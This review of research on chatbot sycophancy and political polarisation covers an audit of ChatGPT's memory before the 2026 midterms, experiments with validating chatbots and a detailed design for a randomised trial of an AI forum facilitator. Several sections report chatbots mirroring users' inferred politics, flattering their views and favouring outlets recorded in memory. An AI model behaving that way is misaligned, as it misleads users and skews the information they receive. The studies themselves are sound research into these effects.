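The Algorithms+Elections Project, based at Princeton, tested how ChatGPT's memory affects its answers in people's own accounts. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT election questions. It asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off, because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing else changes. Two language models, given no information about whether memory was on, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

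With memory on, answers moved 0.10 SD towards the participant's own party, which is less than a tenth of a point on that scale. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, both with memory on. One went to a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy. The raters scored it −3, whereas an answer to the same question with memory off scored 0. A small average shift can therefore include a few large ones, although some of the difference between any two answers is due to chance.

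The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. They measured ChatGPT's answers, not the participants' attitudes, so the audit does not show that anyone became more partisan. It may also understate how much ChatGPT adapts to its users, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

An assistant has to work out someone's politics before it can mirror them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then had two models write political explanations with and without access to these conversations, and the students rated how well each explanation reflected their own views. Access to the conversations brought the explanations closer to a student's views only when the model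 had inferred those views correctly. In those cases, ratings rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred politics at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%.

Memory can also influence which sources an assistant cites. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five questions about the midterms, using the same ten search results each time. Only the model's memory of the user changed, usually by a single sentence. When it recorded that the user liked to read a particular left-leaning outlet, that outlet appeared among the first three sources cited 33 percentage points more often. The effect was almost the same for centrist outlets, while a memory that the user kept a houseplant made no detectable difference. The Princeton team found no substantial change in sources, perhaps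 because an assistant's memory rarely records so directly where a user likes to get their news.

### Choosing a like-minded assistant

Even if each assistant gave all its users the same answers, people could still sort themselves politically by choosing different assistants. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. Politics predicted people's choices even when they earned money for accurate answers, and 71% of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred.

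Sorting could also change the models, because companies use people's ratings of answers in training. To test this, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on simulated ratings. Democrats supplied 90% of the ratings for one copy, and Republicans supplied 90% for the other. The copies then chose different answers to between 12% and 41% of new survey questions on which the parties disagree widely, depending on the model family. On average, each copy's answers leaned towards the party that supplied most of its ratings.

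The researchers made the audiences deliberately lopsided to see whether the process could work. With less intensive training, two of the model families differed on only 3% to 4% of questions. In a small test with another model, replacing the separate ratings with ratings from the whole population reduced disagreement from 32% to 4%. A company with a partisan audience could prevent most of the drift by training on ratings from a balanced sample, but it might not want to, since its users may have chosen the assistant for its politics.

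### Whether agreeable chatbots make people more extreme

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, some with one instructed to question them, and some with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

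In experiments, validating chatbots, which had instructions to flatter, made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and questioning chatbots did the opposite. People preferred the validating chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the questioning ones as highly biased. The standard chatbots in the same experiments had no effect on political attitudes, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026).

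Conlon and Schwardmann tested a chatbot designed to be about as sycophantic as ordinary assistants, along with a more sycophantic version. They recruited 1,510 US adults, each of whom completed ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or rating an economic policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then chatted with one of the two chatbots or neither, and then made a final decision.

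In the standard chats, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the participant's initial leaning. Yet the distance between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth, compared with no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the distance to grow. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of considerations supported the participant's leaning. Most of the convergence disappeared, but people did not end up further apart than with no chat.

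A one-sided chatbot can bring people closer together because it still gives them points they had not considered. If 62% of its points support a person's leaning, she might have thought of few of the other 38% on her own. Users may also discount some of the agreement because they expect it. Conlon and Schwardmann found more convergence among people who used AI at least weekly, which fits this explanation, although frequent users may differ in other ways.

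The result may not apply fully to partisan politics. Deciding how much to invest rarely involves party loyalty, and someone who has argued about abortion for years has probably heard most of the opposing points. But the experiment shows that measuring sycophancy in a chatbot's answers is not enough to predict how the chatbot affects the user.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, reached a similar conclusion on a more divisive subject. In their experiment, 616 people in the UK rated whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough on an 11-point scale. Some then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. When GPT-4o was not told to take a side, it was sycophantic in 98% of conversations, but opinions still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". People who initially disagreed with that position moved more,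 which would bring opinions closer together. The chatbot seems to have moved people towards its own leaning while appearing to support theirs.

Frantzi and colleagues found no link between sycophancy and opinion change, but almost every conversation was sycophantic, leaving few others for comparison. The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues provides stronger evidence, as it separated facts from validation. One-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in extremity and certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Similarly, in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did. An assistant that leaves out the best opposing arguments could therefore make people more extreme even without flattering them, while a friendly assistant that mentions those arguments may do little harm.

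It is less clear whether companies have a reason to leave them out. In one set of experiments, people preferred being validated to being challenged, but in the other they found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the standard one. Both results could hold if people like agreement only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. All of them favoured the user's side on average, but sycophancy showed no clear upward trend after 2024.

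### The claim that chatbots moderate opinion

John Burn-Murdoch's claim in the *Financial Times* in March 2026 that chatbots draw people towards moderate, expert-backed positions relies on a simulation, which James Rosen-Birch describes and criticises in UnHerd (2026). Language models played the users, half of them with political beliefs based on survey data, and discussed politics with the leading chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's opinion after the conversation as a weighted average:

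new opinion = 0.8 × user's opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's position

The voter from the earlier example scores 85 on support for stricter border controls. If the assistant's answer scores 45, her score falls to 77. If the assistant mirrors her a little and its answer scores 50, her score falls to 78. She becomes more moderate in both cases, and the mirroring reduces the shift by only one point.

This result follows from the formula, which moves a user towards the chatbot's position wherever that is. The simulation can therefore show whether chatbots' answers are more moderate than hardliners' views, but not whether the answers change anyone's mind. As Rosen-Birch points out, the 20% weight is supposed to come from the UK persuasion experiments, in which models were instructed to persuade. Ordinary assistants have no such instructions. With a weight of 2%, an answer at 50 would move the voter only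 from 85 to 84.3.

The formula also rules out the effect that critics of sycophancy fear. Suppose a man at 70 talks with a chatbot whose position is also 70. The formula keeps him at 70, but if the chatbot gives him three new arguments for his side, he may end at 75. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people became more extreme after hearing one-sided facts.

Rosen-Birch exaggerates when he writes that Burn-Murdoch ignores sycophancy completely, because Burn-Murdoch's result held even when the chatbots had information about the user's politics. Some of Timoneda's scripted conversations support Burn-Murdoch. GPT-5.5's answers on abortion were about two points more conservative for strongly conservative users than for users who had revealed nothing, but at 4.82 they were still close to the middle of the scale. Grok and DeepSeek seldom took a position with strongly conservative users,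 but when they did, their answers averaged about 0.1, close to the conservative end.

### What the assistant replaces

Whether an assistant moderates its users' information also depends on where they would otherwise get it. Suppose the voter at 85 and an opponent at 15 both start using an assistant that mirrors each of them slightly, so that its answers average 50 for her and 40 for him.

An assistant with the same slant can narrow or widen the gap between the accounts the two of them receive, depending on what it replaces. If it replaces partisan media that averaged 90 for her and 10 for him, the gap shrinks from 80 points to 10. If it replaces a broadcaster that gave them both the same account at 45, the gap grows from zero to 10 points.

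Most people will probably keep some of their old sources. If the assistant replaces only a tenth of the time these two spend on partisan media, the average position they hear is 86 for her and 13 for him, a gap of 73 points instead of 80.

Kotran limits his version of the moderating argument to people who use a chatbot instead of scrolling through a feed, and it is unclear how many do. He cites a 2026 Pew survey which found that 42% of US adults used chatbots to search for information, more than for any other purpose. For many of them, an assistant may mainly replace a search engine. Search engines show fairly similar results to people with different politics, but people choose which links to open. Switching to an assistant could therefore make their information either more or less one-sided.

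None of the studies above recorded what participants would have read or watched without the assistant. They also focused on answers, opinions and decisions rather than hostility between parties. Large changes to social media feeds have had little effect on that hostility, so a slant as small as the one in the Princeton audit is unlikely to increase it much on its own.

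## How to design a trial in an online community

No experiment described so far has put an AI facilitator into established political communities and followed their members for months. A trial could do this by recruiting several hundred US political forums, each with members from both parties, and adding an agent labelled as an AI to the discussions in some of them. When a quarrel starts, the agent would ask people to explain their views and restate each side's argument without the insults. When someone misdescribes the other party's voters, it would supply survey figures. The trial would mainly test whether members end up warmer towards the other party than they would have been without the agent.

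### Why randomising members is not enough

In the simplest design, researchers pick half of each forum's members at random, let the facilitator reply only to them, and compare the two halves afterwards. But the untreated members read the same threads, so they see the facilitator's replies to other people and argue with opponents whom it may have calmed down. Because of this interference, their answers don't show what would have happened without a facilitator.

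Suppose that members of forums without a facilitator rate the other party at 20 on average. In a forum where the facilitator replies to half of the members, their average rating rises to 22 and the other members' to 21. Comparing the two groups within that forum gives an effect of 1 point, although the members who received replies gained 2. If the facilitator replied to everyone, the average might reach 23, a gain three times the trial's estimate.

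Interference can also make a trial show a benefit when there is none. Suppose the facilitator protects the members it replies to, and people looking for a fight turn on the others instead. Treated members stay at 20 and untreated members fall to 19. The trial again finds a difference of 1 point, but only because the untreated half of the forum has become colder.

Messages on social media affect people who never received them. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) describes the 2012 Facebook experiment on voting, in which a message shown to some of 61 million users also influenced those users' friends and friends of friends.

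Randomising individuals can still be right when only one person sees the treatment and the outcome is what that person does next. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports an experiment, run with Reddit's help, that randomly assigned 97,616 people in 33 communities as they opened the form for drafting a post. This design can test whether the guidance improves someone's own post. It is less suited to testing whether the community became friendlier, because the control group reads the improved posts too.

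Researchers can also randomise threads, as *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms* did when it tested announcements of community rules in 2,190 discussions on a science forum. This works for measuring behaviour within a thread. But most regular members will read threads with and without a facilitator, so a survey cannot compare members who had one with members who did not. To measure lasting attitudes, researchers have to randomise whole forums.

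### Direct, spillover and total effects

Randomising whole forums shows what a facilitator does for a community, but not how much of the effect reaches people it never addresses. To measure that, researchers can also vary the share of members to whom it replies. The invented results above then look like this:

| Share of members the facilitator replies to | Treated members' average | Untreated members' average |
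|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| Half | 22 | 21 |
| All | 23 | – |

Write *Y*(1, *s*) for the average outcome of treated members when the facilitator replies to a share *s* of the forum, and *Y*(0, *s*) for the average among the others. Three effects follow:

direct effect = *Y*(1, *s*) − *Y*(0, *s*)

spillover effect = *Y*(0, *s*) − *Y*(0, 0)

total effect = *Y*(1, *s*) − *Y*(0, 0)

In the half-treated forums, the direct effect is 22 − 21 = 1 point and the spillover effect is 21 − 20 = 1 point, which add up to a total effect of 2 points. When the facilitator replies to everyone, the total effect is 3 points, which is the figure that matters to a forum owner deciding whether to install the facilitator. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) also discusses an overall effect, which averages over treated and untreated members. Here it is 21.5 − 20 = 1.5 points, the gain an owner could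 expect if only half the members received replies.

A computer first randomly assigns each forum to have the facilitator reply to none, half or all of its members. In the forums assigned to half, it then randomly picks which members will get replies. Statisticians call this a randomised saturation design. According to *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022), Hudgens and Halloran proposed it in 2008 as a compromise between treating the same share of every group and treating either all or none of each group. Treating the same share of every group gives more precise estimates, but interference is likely to bias them more.

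Some forums must have no facilitator. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* gives an example in which two thirds of members are treated in half the groups and one third in the other half. This design can show whether the share of members treated matters, but not what would have happened without any treatment, because every group contains treated people.

Researchers can analyse the results with regression. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) shows that regression can give the same estimates and margins of error as methods built specially for these designs. Researchers can also test directly for spillovers. If the facilitator has no influence on people it does not reply to, an untreated member would give the same answers in a half-treated forum as in a forum without a facilitator. Researchers can reshuffle the assignment on a computer many times and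 see how often a difference as large as the real one appears by chance. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu and Shaikh, 2026) develops tests of this kind, including one for whether any member's spillover exceeds a limit set in advance.

This design assumes that influence stays within a forum. Influence will spread between two forums if many people belong to both or the same moderators run them. Before assigning treatments, researchers should therefore check how much memberships overlap and treat forums that share many members as a single unit.

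### How many people and forums the trial needs

The calculation begins with two groups of unrelated people. Measured in SDs, the difference between the averages of two groups of *n* people has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(2/*n*). By the usual 5% standard, the observed difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary from trial to trial, so for a four-in-five chance of passing that mark, the true effect *d* has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting *d* equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives the number of people per arm:

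*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.68 / *d*²

The size of the expected effect matters most because the formula squares it. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.36 SD, and detecting an effect of that size takes only about 120 people per arm. The feed rankings tested by Stray and colleagues reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 SD, which would take about 17,400 people per arm to detect. It is safer to plan for the smaller effect because a facilitator in a forum resembles a changed feed more than a private conversation.

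Surveying participants before the trial reduces the sample size needed. Someone who rates the other party at 5 in January will probably still give a low rating in April, and researchers can subtract that predictable part in the analysis. If the two ratings correlate at *r*, the remaining variance is 1 − *r*² of the original. With an assumed correlation of 0.8, that fraction is 0.36, which reduces the required sample from 17,400 to about 6,300.

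Members of the same forum are not unrelated, however. They read the same quarrels and the same news, so their ratings drift together, and each additional member tells the researchers less than a stranger would. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the remaining variance that lies between forums rather than between members of one forum. With *m* members per forum and an intraclass correlation of *ρ*, the required number grows by a factor of

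1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

For forums of 50 members and an assumed *ρ* of 0.02, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. The trial then needs about 12,400 people, or roughly 250 forums, per arm.

| Step | Assumption | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect, unrelated people | 0.36 SD | 120 |
| Small effect, unrelated people | 0.03 SD | 17,400 |
| Small effect with a baseline survey | Correlation of 0.8 | 6,300 |
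| The same in forums of 50 | Intraclass correlation of 0.02 | 12,400 (250 forums) |

The baseline correlation of 0.8 and the intraclass correlation of 0.02 are guesses that a pilot should replace, and the number of forums needed is sensitive to both. If the intraclass correlation were 0.05, the trial would need about 430 forums per arm. If the baseline correlation were 0.6, it would need about 440. Surveying more people in each forum helps much less than adding forums. Even with 500 members surveyed per forum, the trial would need about 140 forums per arm, and it would need at least about 125 however many members were surveyed.

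The 50 members also have to answer the final survey. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, 16,823 people answered the first survey but only 3,739 (22%) answered the last. At that rate, a forum needs 225 participants at the start to have 50 at the end. If each forum starts with 50 and ends with 11, the trial needs about 680 forums per arm.

The closest precedent for the facilitator trial was far smaller. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, created six private communities on Reddit and randomly assigned 520 Americans to them for four weeks. Two communities paid members for commenting, two had moderation and reminders to stay civil, and two had neither. Keeping the communities apart prevented interference between the treatments. But if the intraclass correlation was 0.02, the roughly 174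 people in each arm provided about as much information as 64 independent participants. With only two communities per arm, researchers could also mistake the effect of a feud in one community for a treatment effect.

Under the same assumptions, a trial with 250 forums assigned to each of the three shares, or 750 in total, could detect a total effect of 0.03 SD, a direct effect of about the same size and a spillover effect of 0.033 SD. Each half-treated forum contributes only 25 treated and 25 untreated people, but the direct effect needs no more forums than the total effect because both groups share the same quarrels and news. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (Jiang, Imai and Malani, 2020) provides formulas for planning such trials more exactly.

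### What to compare the facilitator with

If forums with the AI facilitator do better than forums without one, the AI may not be the reason. Members might be responding to the extra attention, the information the facilitator gives, or facilitation of any kind. Adding arms to the trial can separate these explanations.

| Comparison arm | What members encounter | What a difference from the AI facilitator would show |
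|---|---|---|
| No change | The forum as it was | The effect of the whole package |
| Neutral AI | An AI with the same label that posts as often, but only about rules and practical questions | The effect of what the facilitator writes, beyond the presence of an AI |
| Human facilitator | A trained person with the same instructions | The effect of using an AI for the job |
| Static text | A pinned post with the same advice and survey figures | The effect of responding to people, beyond the information |

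The control AI has to be neutral. Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann (2025), in *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat*, note that the control chatbot in Walter's Ukraine experiment was instructed to reinforce people's confidence in their views. A control that hardened those views would make the treatment look better. Researchers can also use a neutral AI to isolate the effect of one feature. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), groups of students held discussions without AI, with generic AI agents or with AI agents that had personas. Comparing the two AI conditions shows the effect of the personas.

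A human facilitator writes more slowly than an AI, and much of the AI's advantage in the contest with expert persuaders came from how much it wrote. The trial could limit the AI to the number and length of posts that a person can manage. This limit would make the comparison fairer, but the AI would be less active than one a forum would probably install. Paying human facilitators would also be expensive. If each forum needs five hours a week for 12 weeks, 250 forums need 15,000 facilitator hours.

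The AI label may itself change how people react. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), accounts that appeared to belong to humans or bots gave Reddit users symbolic awards. The accounts praised the recipient's logic, emotional sensitivity or moral integrity, or explained that the award came from a lottery. Both kinds of account used all four reasons, so the researchers could separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message. Lottery awards from bots could reduce people's activity. A trial that discloses its AI cannot present it as human, but human facilitators could post AI-drafted replies and tell members that they are doing so.

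All arms of the trial should run at the same time. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) randomly assigned sessions to three conditions in July and August 2025, then ran a fourth in May 2026. Political events in between, or differences in who signed up, could explain any difference between the fourth condition and the other three.

The full design has six arms, including the half-treated forums. At 250 forums per arm, it would need 1,500 forums and 75,000 completed surveys, which few projects could afford. With 100 forums per arm, it would need 600 forums and could detect a difference of about 0.047 SD between any two arms. A team with fewer forums should keep the no-change and static-text arms and drop the others. The static-text arm matters because Walter's fixed text did about as well as his chatbot, and a forum has little reason to install a facilitator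 if a pinned post works as well.

### What to measure

The trial should measure attitudes, behaviour and the network of who replies to whom. The main attitude measure is warmth towards the other party, reported separately from warmth towards one's own. The survey should also cover perceived polarisation, support for democratic norms and members' opinions on a few policies. If Republicans' policy opinions change and Democrats' do not, the facilitator may be favouring one party.

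To measure behaviour, the researchers can count each member's replies to people from the other party, hostile posts, and posts that moderators remove. The only survey answer they need for these counts is each member's party. The counts also help them check whether people behave differently after a good conversation. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users to talk with a chatbot after moderators had removed one of their comments and a classifier had rated it toxic. In the second version of the experiment, about a third of the conversations showed some self-reflection, and some users promised to behave better. But over four weeks, the researchers found no clear difference between the chatbot group and a control group in how toxic their comments were or how often moderators removed them.

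The trial's outcome measures must exclude the facilitator's own posts. If 20 of a forum's 100 daily posts are hostile and the facilitator adds 25 polite ones, the hostile share falls from 20% to 16%, even though no member has behaved differently.

A change in who posts can have a similar effect. In the experiment by Oswald and colleagues, only 331 of the 520 participants ever commented, and among those who did, people who saw the discussion as toxic tended to comment more. If a facilitator persuades quiet members to post, the average post becomes friendlier even if the hostile members write the same posts as before. Readers may welcome that, but it does not mean anyone has become less hostile. Researchers can distinguish a change in who posts from a change in members' behaviour by counting hostile posts per member for everyone who belonged to the forum at the start.

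To measure who talks to whom, the researchers can compare each forum's E-I index with the value expected by chance, and count how many cross-party exchanges continue beyond the first reply. They should report civil and hostile exchanges separately, because the index treats them alike. Each forum has only one index value, however many members it has, so 250 forums per arm provide 250 values per arm. By the same formula, the trial could detect a difference as small as 0.25 standard deviations of the index across forums, or 0.15 if each forum's index before the trial correlated at 0.8 with its index during the trial. The trial could therefore detect a small change in warmth but miss a modest change in who talks to whom.

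The facilitator trial should admit only forums that have enough members from both parties and had a minimum rate of hostile posts in the previous month. Members of the communities created by Oswald and colleagues mostly held similar opinions and rarely posted toxic comments in any condition, so a civility message could hardly reduce hostility there.

### Decisions to make before the trial starts

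The researchers should publish their main outcome, comparisons, exclusions and method of analysis before they assign any forum. This preregistration prevents them from choosing whichever result looks best. It works less well with many main outcomes. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) lists ten for the trial by Stray and colleagues. If ten unrelated outcomes each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 40%. Dividing the 5% threshold by ten would solve this, but the trial would then need about 70% more people. Choosing out-party warmth as the only main outcome would avoid the problem without requiring more people.

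That registration also shows why the plan should cover response rates. It listed an estimate of up to 12,000 people still taking part at the end, about three times as many as answered the last survey, and its field for the smallest detectable effect was blank. The plan for the facilitator trial should give the smallest effect the trial could detect at both a pessimistic and an optimistic response rate.

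Members should join the study and answer the baseline survey before anyone knows which forums will get the facilitator. If they knew beforehand, people who dislike AI might refuse to join in those forums, and the treatment and control groups would differ from the start. A computer can then put forums with similar size, party balance and hostility into sets, and randomise within each set.

Twelve weeks would be a reasonable length for the trial. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking, so a shorter trial might measure only the effect of novelty. The researchers would survey members after 4 and 12 weeks, switch the facilitator off, and survey them again two weeks and three months later. The first two surveys would show what a permanent facilitator might do, and the last two whether any effect remains without it, which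 earlier research on warmth gives reason to doubt. To follow short-term changes without long questionnaires, the researchers could show each participant one question a week inside the feed, as Stray and colleagues did.

Some people will leave, possibly because of the facilitator. In a forum where 10 members rate the other party at 5 and 40 rate it at 25, the average is 21. If five of the 10 hostile members quit because they find the AI irritating, the average among those who remain rises by 1.8 points to 22.8, although nobody has changed their mind. An effect of 0.03 SD is only about 0.6 points, so a few departures could easily change the average by more than that. The researchers should therefore email a survey to everyone on the original list, including those who have left, and analyse them in the arm to which the computer assigned their forum. They should analyse new members separately,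 because the facilitator may have attracted them.

Researchers also need to set the rules for stopping early before the trial begins. If they check the results five times and stop as soon as one check is significant at the 5% level, their chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. The simplest rule is never to stop early for success, but to allow stopping for harm. An independent group could check the number of hostile posts and moderators' complaints every week, and switch the facilitator off if the numbers exceed a limit that the researchers set beforehand.

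The AI has to stay the same throughout the trial. Foote and colleagues changed models during theirs, so early participants talked with GPT-3.5 and later ones with GPT-4. They included the model in their statistical analysis, but because the switch came at one point in time, differences between the models are hard to separate from other changes over the period. Companies often give each version a dated name, such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, and the trial should use one of these rather than a name that always points to the latest version. A model with downloadable weights, run on the researchers' own server, is safer because no company can withdraw it. The facilitator's instructions and the survey figures it uses should also stay fixed. If the model must be replaced, the researchers should switch every AI forum on the same day and report the results from before and after the switch separately.

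### Where to run it without a platform's help

A platform could run this trial on its own systems, but few researchers get that access. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the alternatives and finds a persistent trade-off. Surveys, purpose-built environments and simulations keep treatment groups apart but leave out much of what happens on real platforms, while experiments on live platforms are realistic but let the groups influence each other. The paper's scores for these designs are the researchers' own judgements on a three-step scale, so they can guide the choice of design but are not measurements.

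| Setting | Who can see the facilitator | Community | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Only people who install it | Existing | Other members cannot join the conversation |
| Purpose-built platform | Everyone | Strangers | Little at stake for members |
| New private forums on an existing platform | Everyone | New | Members have no shared history |
| Partnership with moderators | Everyone | Existing | Few moderators agree |
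| Open platform such as Bluesky | Depends on which component researchers change | Existing | Technical work and voluntary sign-up |

Browser extensions suit changes to one person's feed. *Outer Limits* (2026) presents a tool that goes further by changing content within Reddit's own pages, and reports a test with 219 participants of how convincing the changes looked. But a facilitator can't do its job if it appears only in one member's browser. The other members couldn't see its question, so a public reply to it would make no sense to them.

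Purpose-built platforms give researchers the most control. *Deliberate Lab* (2025) describes free software for live group experiments in which an AI can take part, which Parisi and colleagues used for their charity discussions. In 12 months, 88 researchers used it to create 597 experiments with a total of 9,195 participants, fewer than a single arm of the facilitator trial needs. Strangers who meet for a few minutes also have no reputation to protect and no old quarrels. These platforms are therefore better for pilots, such as checking that the neutral AI really is neutral or ruling out a version of the facilitator that people dislike.

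Private forums like those of Oswald and colleagues fall in between. Members use a familiar site for weeks, and the researchers decide who joins, so they can balance membership between the parties. But a new community has no established norms or friendships, so researchers can't test whether a facilitator would disturb or repair them.

On open platforms, outsiders can build their own versions of some components. Bluesky lets researchers offer their own feeds, moderation labels or a modified app without asking the company to approve each study. Users have to opt in, which makes consent easier to obtain but limits the number of participants. In an example from Condom-Tibau and colleagues, the modified app hides participants' new posts from everyone outside the study, to avoid involving people who never agreed to take part. In a trial of a facilitator, hiding posts this way would cut participants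 off from many of the people they normally argue with.

Partnerships with moderators come closest to the trial as planned, because the facilitator would join existing communities and be visible to everyone. They also give access to records of removed posts, which Foote and colleagues needed. Enough partners are hard to find, however. Foote and colleagues approached 58 communities, and seven agreed. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) contacted 49 moderation teams, with more than 2,000 moderators in total, and recruited five people. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) found 1,646 active English-language Reddit communities, on all subjects, with at least 500 members and two human moderators.

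If 12% of those agreed, as in the trial by Foote and colleagues, the facilitator trial would have about 200 forums, many of them not about politics. With 100 in each arm, it could detect an effect of about 0.047 SD but would probably miss one of 0.03. A trial large enough to detect the smaller effect would need partners on several platforms, or a company willing to invite forums itself. The forums that accept may also be unusual, since their moderators probably run friendlier communities, or have more trouble with hostility, than moderators who ignore the invitation.

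## Measurement errors that can create or hide an effect

Random assignment makes groups alike on average at the start of a trial, but many errors can arise afterwards. Most effects in this field are small, so an error of two or three points on a 100-point scale can be as large as the effect.

### The comparison group

An effect is a difference between two groups, so it looks larger if the control condition pushes people the other way. Walter describes the control chatbot in his Ukraine experiment as neutral, but it was instructed to confirm participants' views and leave them more confident. Part of the apparent moderation could therefore come from the control group's views hardening.

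His figures suggest that changes in the control group explain a small part of the difference between the groups. In the control group, 9.1% of participants moved closer to the midpoint and 6.7% moved further away, compared with 32.8% and 4.6% of those who used the persuading chatbot. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative grew by 0.04 points in the control group and shrank by 0.28 in the persuasion group, so an eighth of the total difference came from the control group. The control chatbot may still have kept some people from drifting towards the middle. Its instructions to agree with participants also make other comparisons hard to interpret. Participants enjoyed and trusted the persuading chatbot less than the control chatbot, but this may partly reflect the control chatbot's agreement with them.

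The baseline matters more in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, who compared three chatbots with an ally who agreed with the participant. The thermometer gap widened among people who talked with that ally. A second analysis in the paper's supplement can separate this change from the others by using ratings from before and after the chat.

| Chatbot | Change in thermometer gap compared with agreeing ally | Change from before to after the chat |
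|---|---|---|
| Ally who agreed | – | +1.8 |
| Opponent who agreed | −4.8 | −3.0 |
| Ally who disagreed | −2.7 | −1.0 |
| Opponent who disagreed | −2.6 | −0.9 |

The baseline group becoming more polarised accounted for more than a third of the difference for the agreeing opponent and about two thirds for the two disagreeing chatbots. The right-hand column is therefore a better guide for someone offering a chatbot to people who would otherwise have no political conversation. Adding a group that had a neutral conversation would have given an even better estimate.

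### Before-and-after comparisons

The right-hand column also has a weakness, because people's answers can change between two surveys without any treatment. Walter's second experiment relied on changes between surveys to show that each treatment worked. It also left out people who chose the midpoint of the seven-point scale, and leaving them out can itself produce movement towards the middle.

Suppose 100 people waver evenly between 4, the midpoint, and 5. In the first survey, half of them choose 4 and cannot take part. The 50 who choose 5 join the experiment, and when they answer again, half of them choose 4. Their average distance from the midpoint has fallen from 1 to 0.5, although nobody has persuaded them of anything. This is called regression to the mean. If such people made up a fifth of the sample, the sample's average distance would fall by 0.1 points. The actual falls were 0.10 points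 after a chat with a human, 0.14 after a chat with the AI and 0.24 after reading the text. Comparisons between the three treatments are safer, since regression to the mean should affect them all about equally.

A before-and-after comparison can also mislead if the first measurement comes too late. The recruitment platform required Walter to tell people in the human-chat group, before they first rated their opponents, that they would talk with another person. Their average first rating was 56.8 out of 100, compared with 47.8 in the AI group. After the conversations, the human-chat group's rating fell by 2.7 points and the AI group's rose by 2.5. The AI did better by about 5 points in terms of change, but the human-chat group's final rating was still about 4 points higher. The prospect of meeting an opponent may have already improved people's attitudes, in which case the first rating was not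 a true baseline. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring attitudes before anyone learns their group.

Ignoring the starting scores can also distort the result. In his first experiment, Walter compared the groups' attitudes towards opponents using only their scores after the chat. The group that talked to the persuading chatbot had started 2.5 points higher on understanding opponents and 2.7 points lower on warmth towards them. Both differences could be due to chance, but they probably make the gain in understanding look larger than it was, and they could hide a small gain in warmth. Adjusting for each person's starting score would correct for this.

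The study in which Lira Luttges and colleagues found a 4.3-point rise in warmth had no control group either. The published averages from their last study imply that people who debated about cats and dogs became no warmer towards Republicans when asked the same question again. This is only a rough check, but repeating the question probably does not explain the rise.

### Demand effects and immediate answers

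Participants who guess what the researchers hope to find may adjust their answers to fit, which is known as a demand effect. This usually exaggerates the result, although people who resent being steered may answer the other way. To gauge the problem, Walter cites research by Jonathan de Quidt and colleagues, who deliberately signalled to participants in economic experiments what they expected. The average demand effect was about 0.13 SD, less than a third of the 0.42 SD by which Walter's chatbot moderated opinions.

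He also argues that participants could not easily tell which answer was desirable. That is less convincing, because the chatbot had instructions to make clear that it considered the moderate position best. His disguised survey a month later is better evidence.

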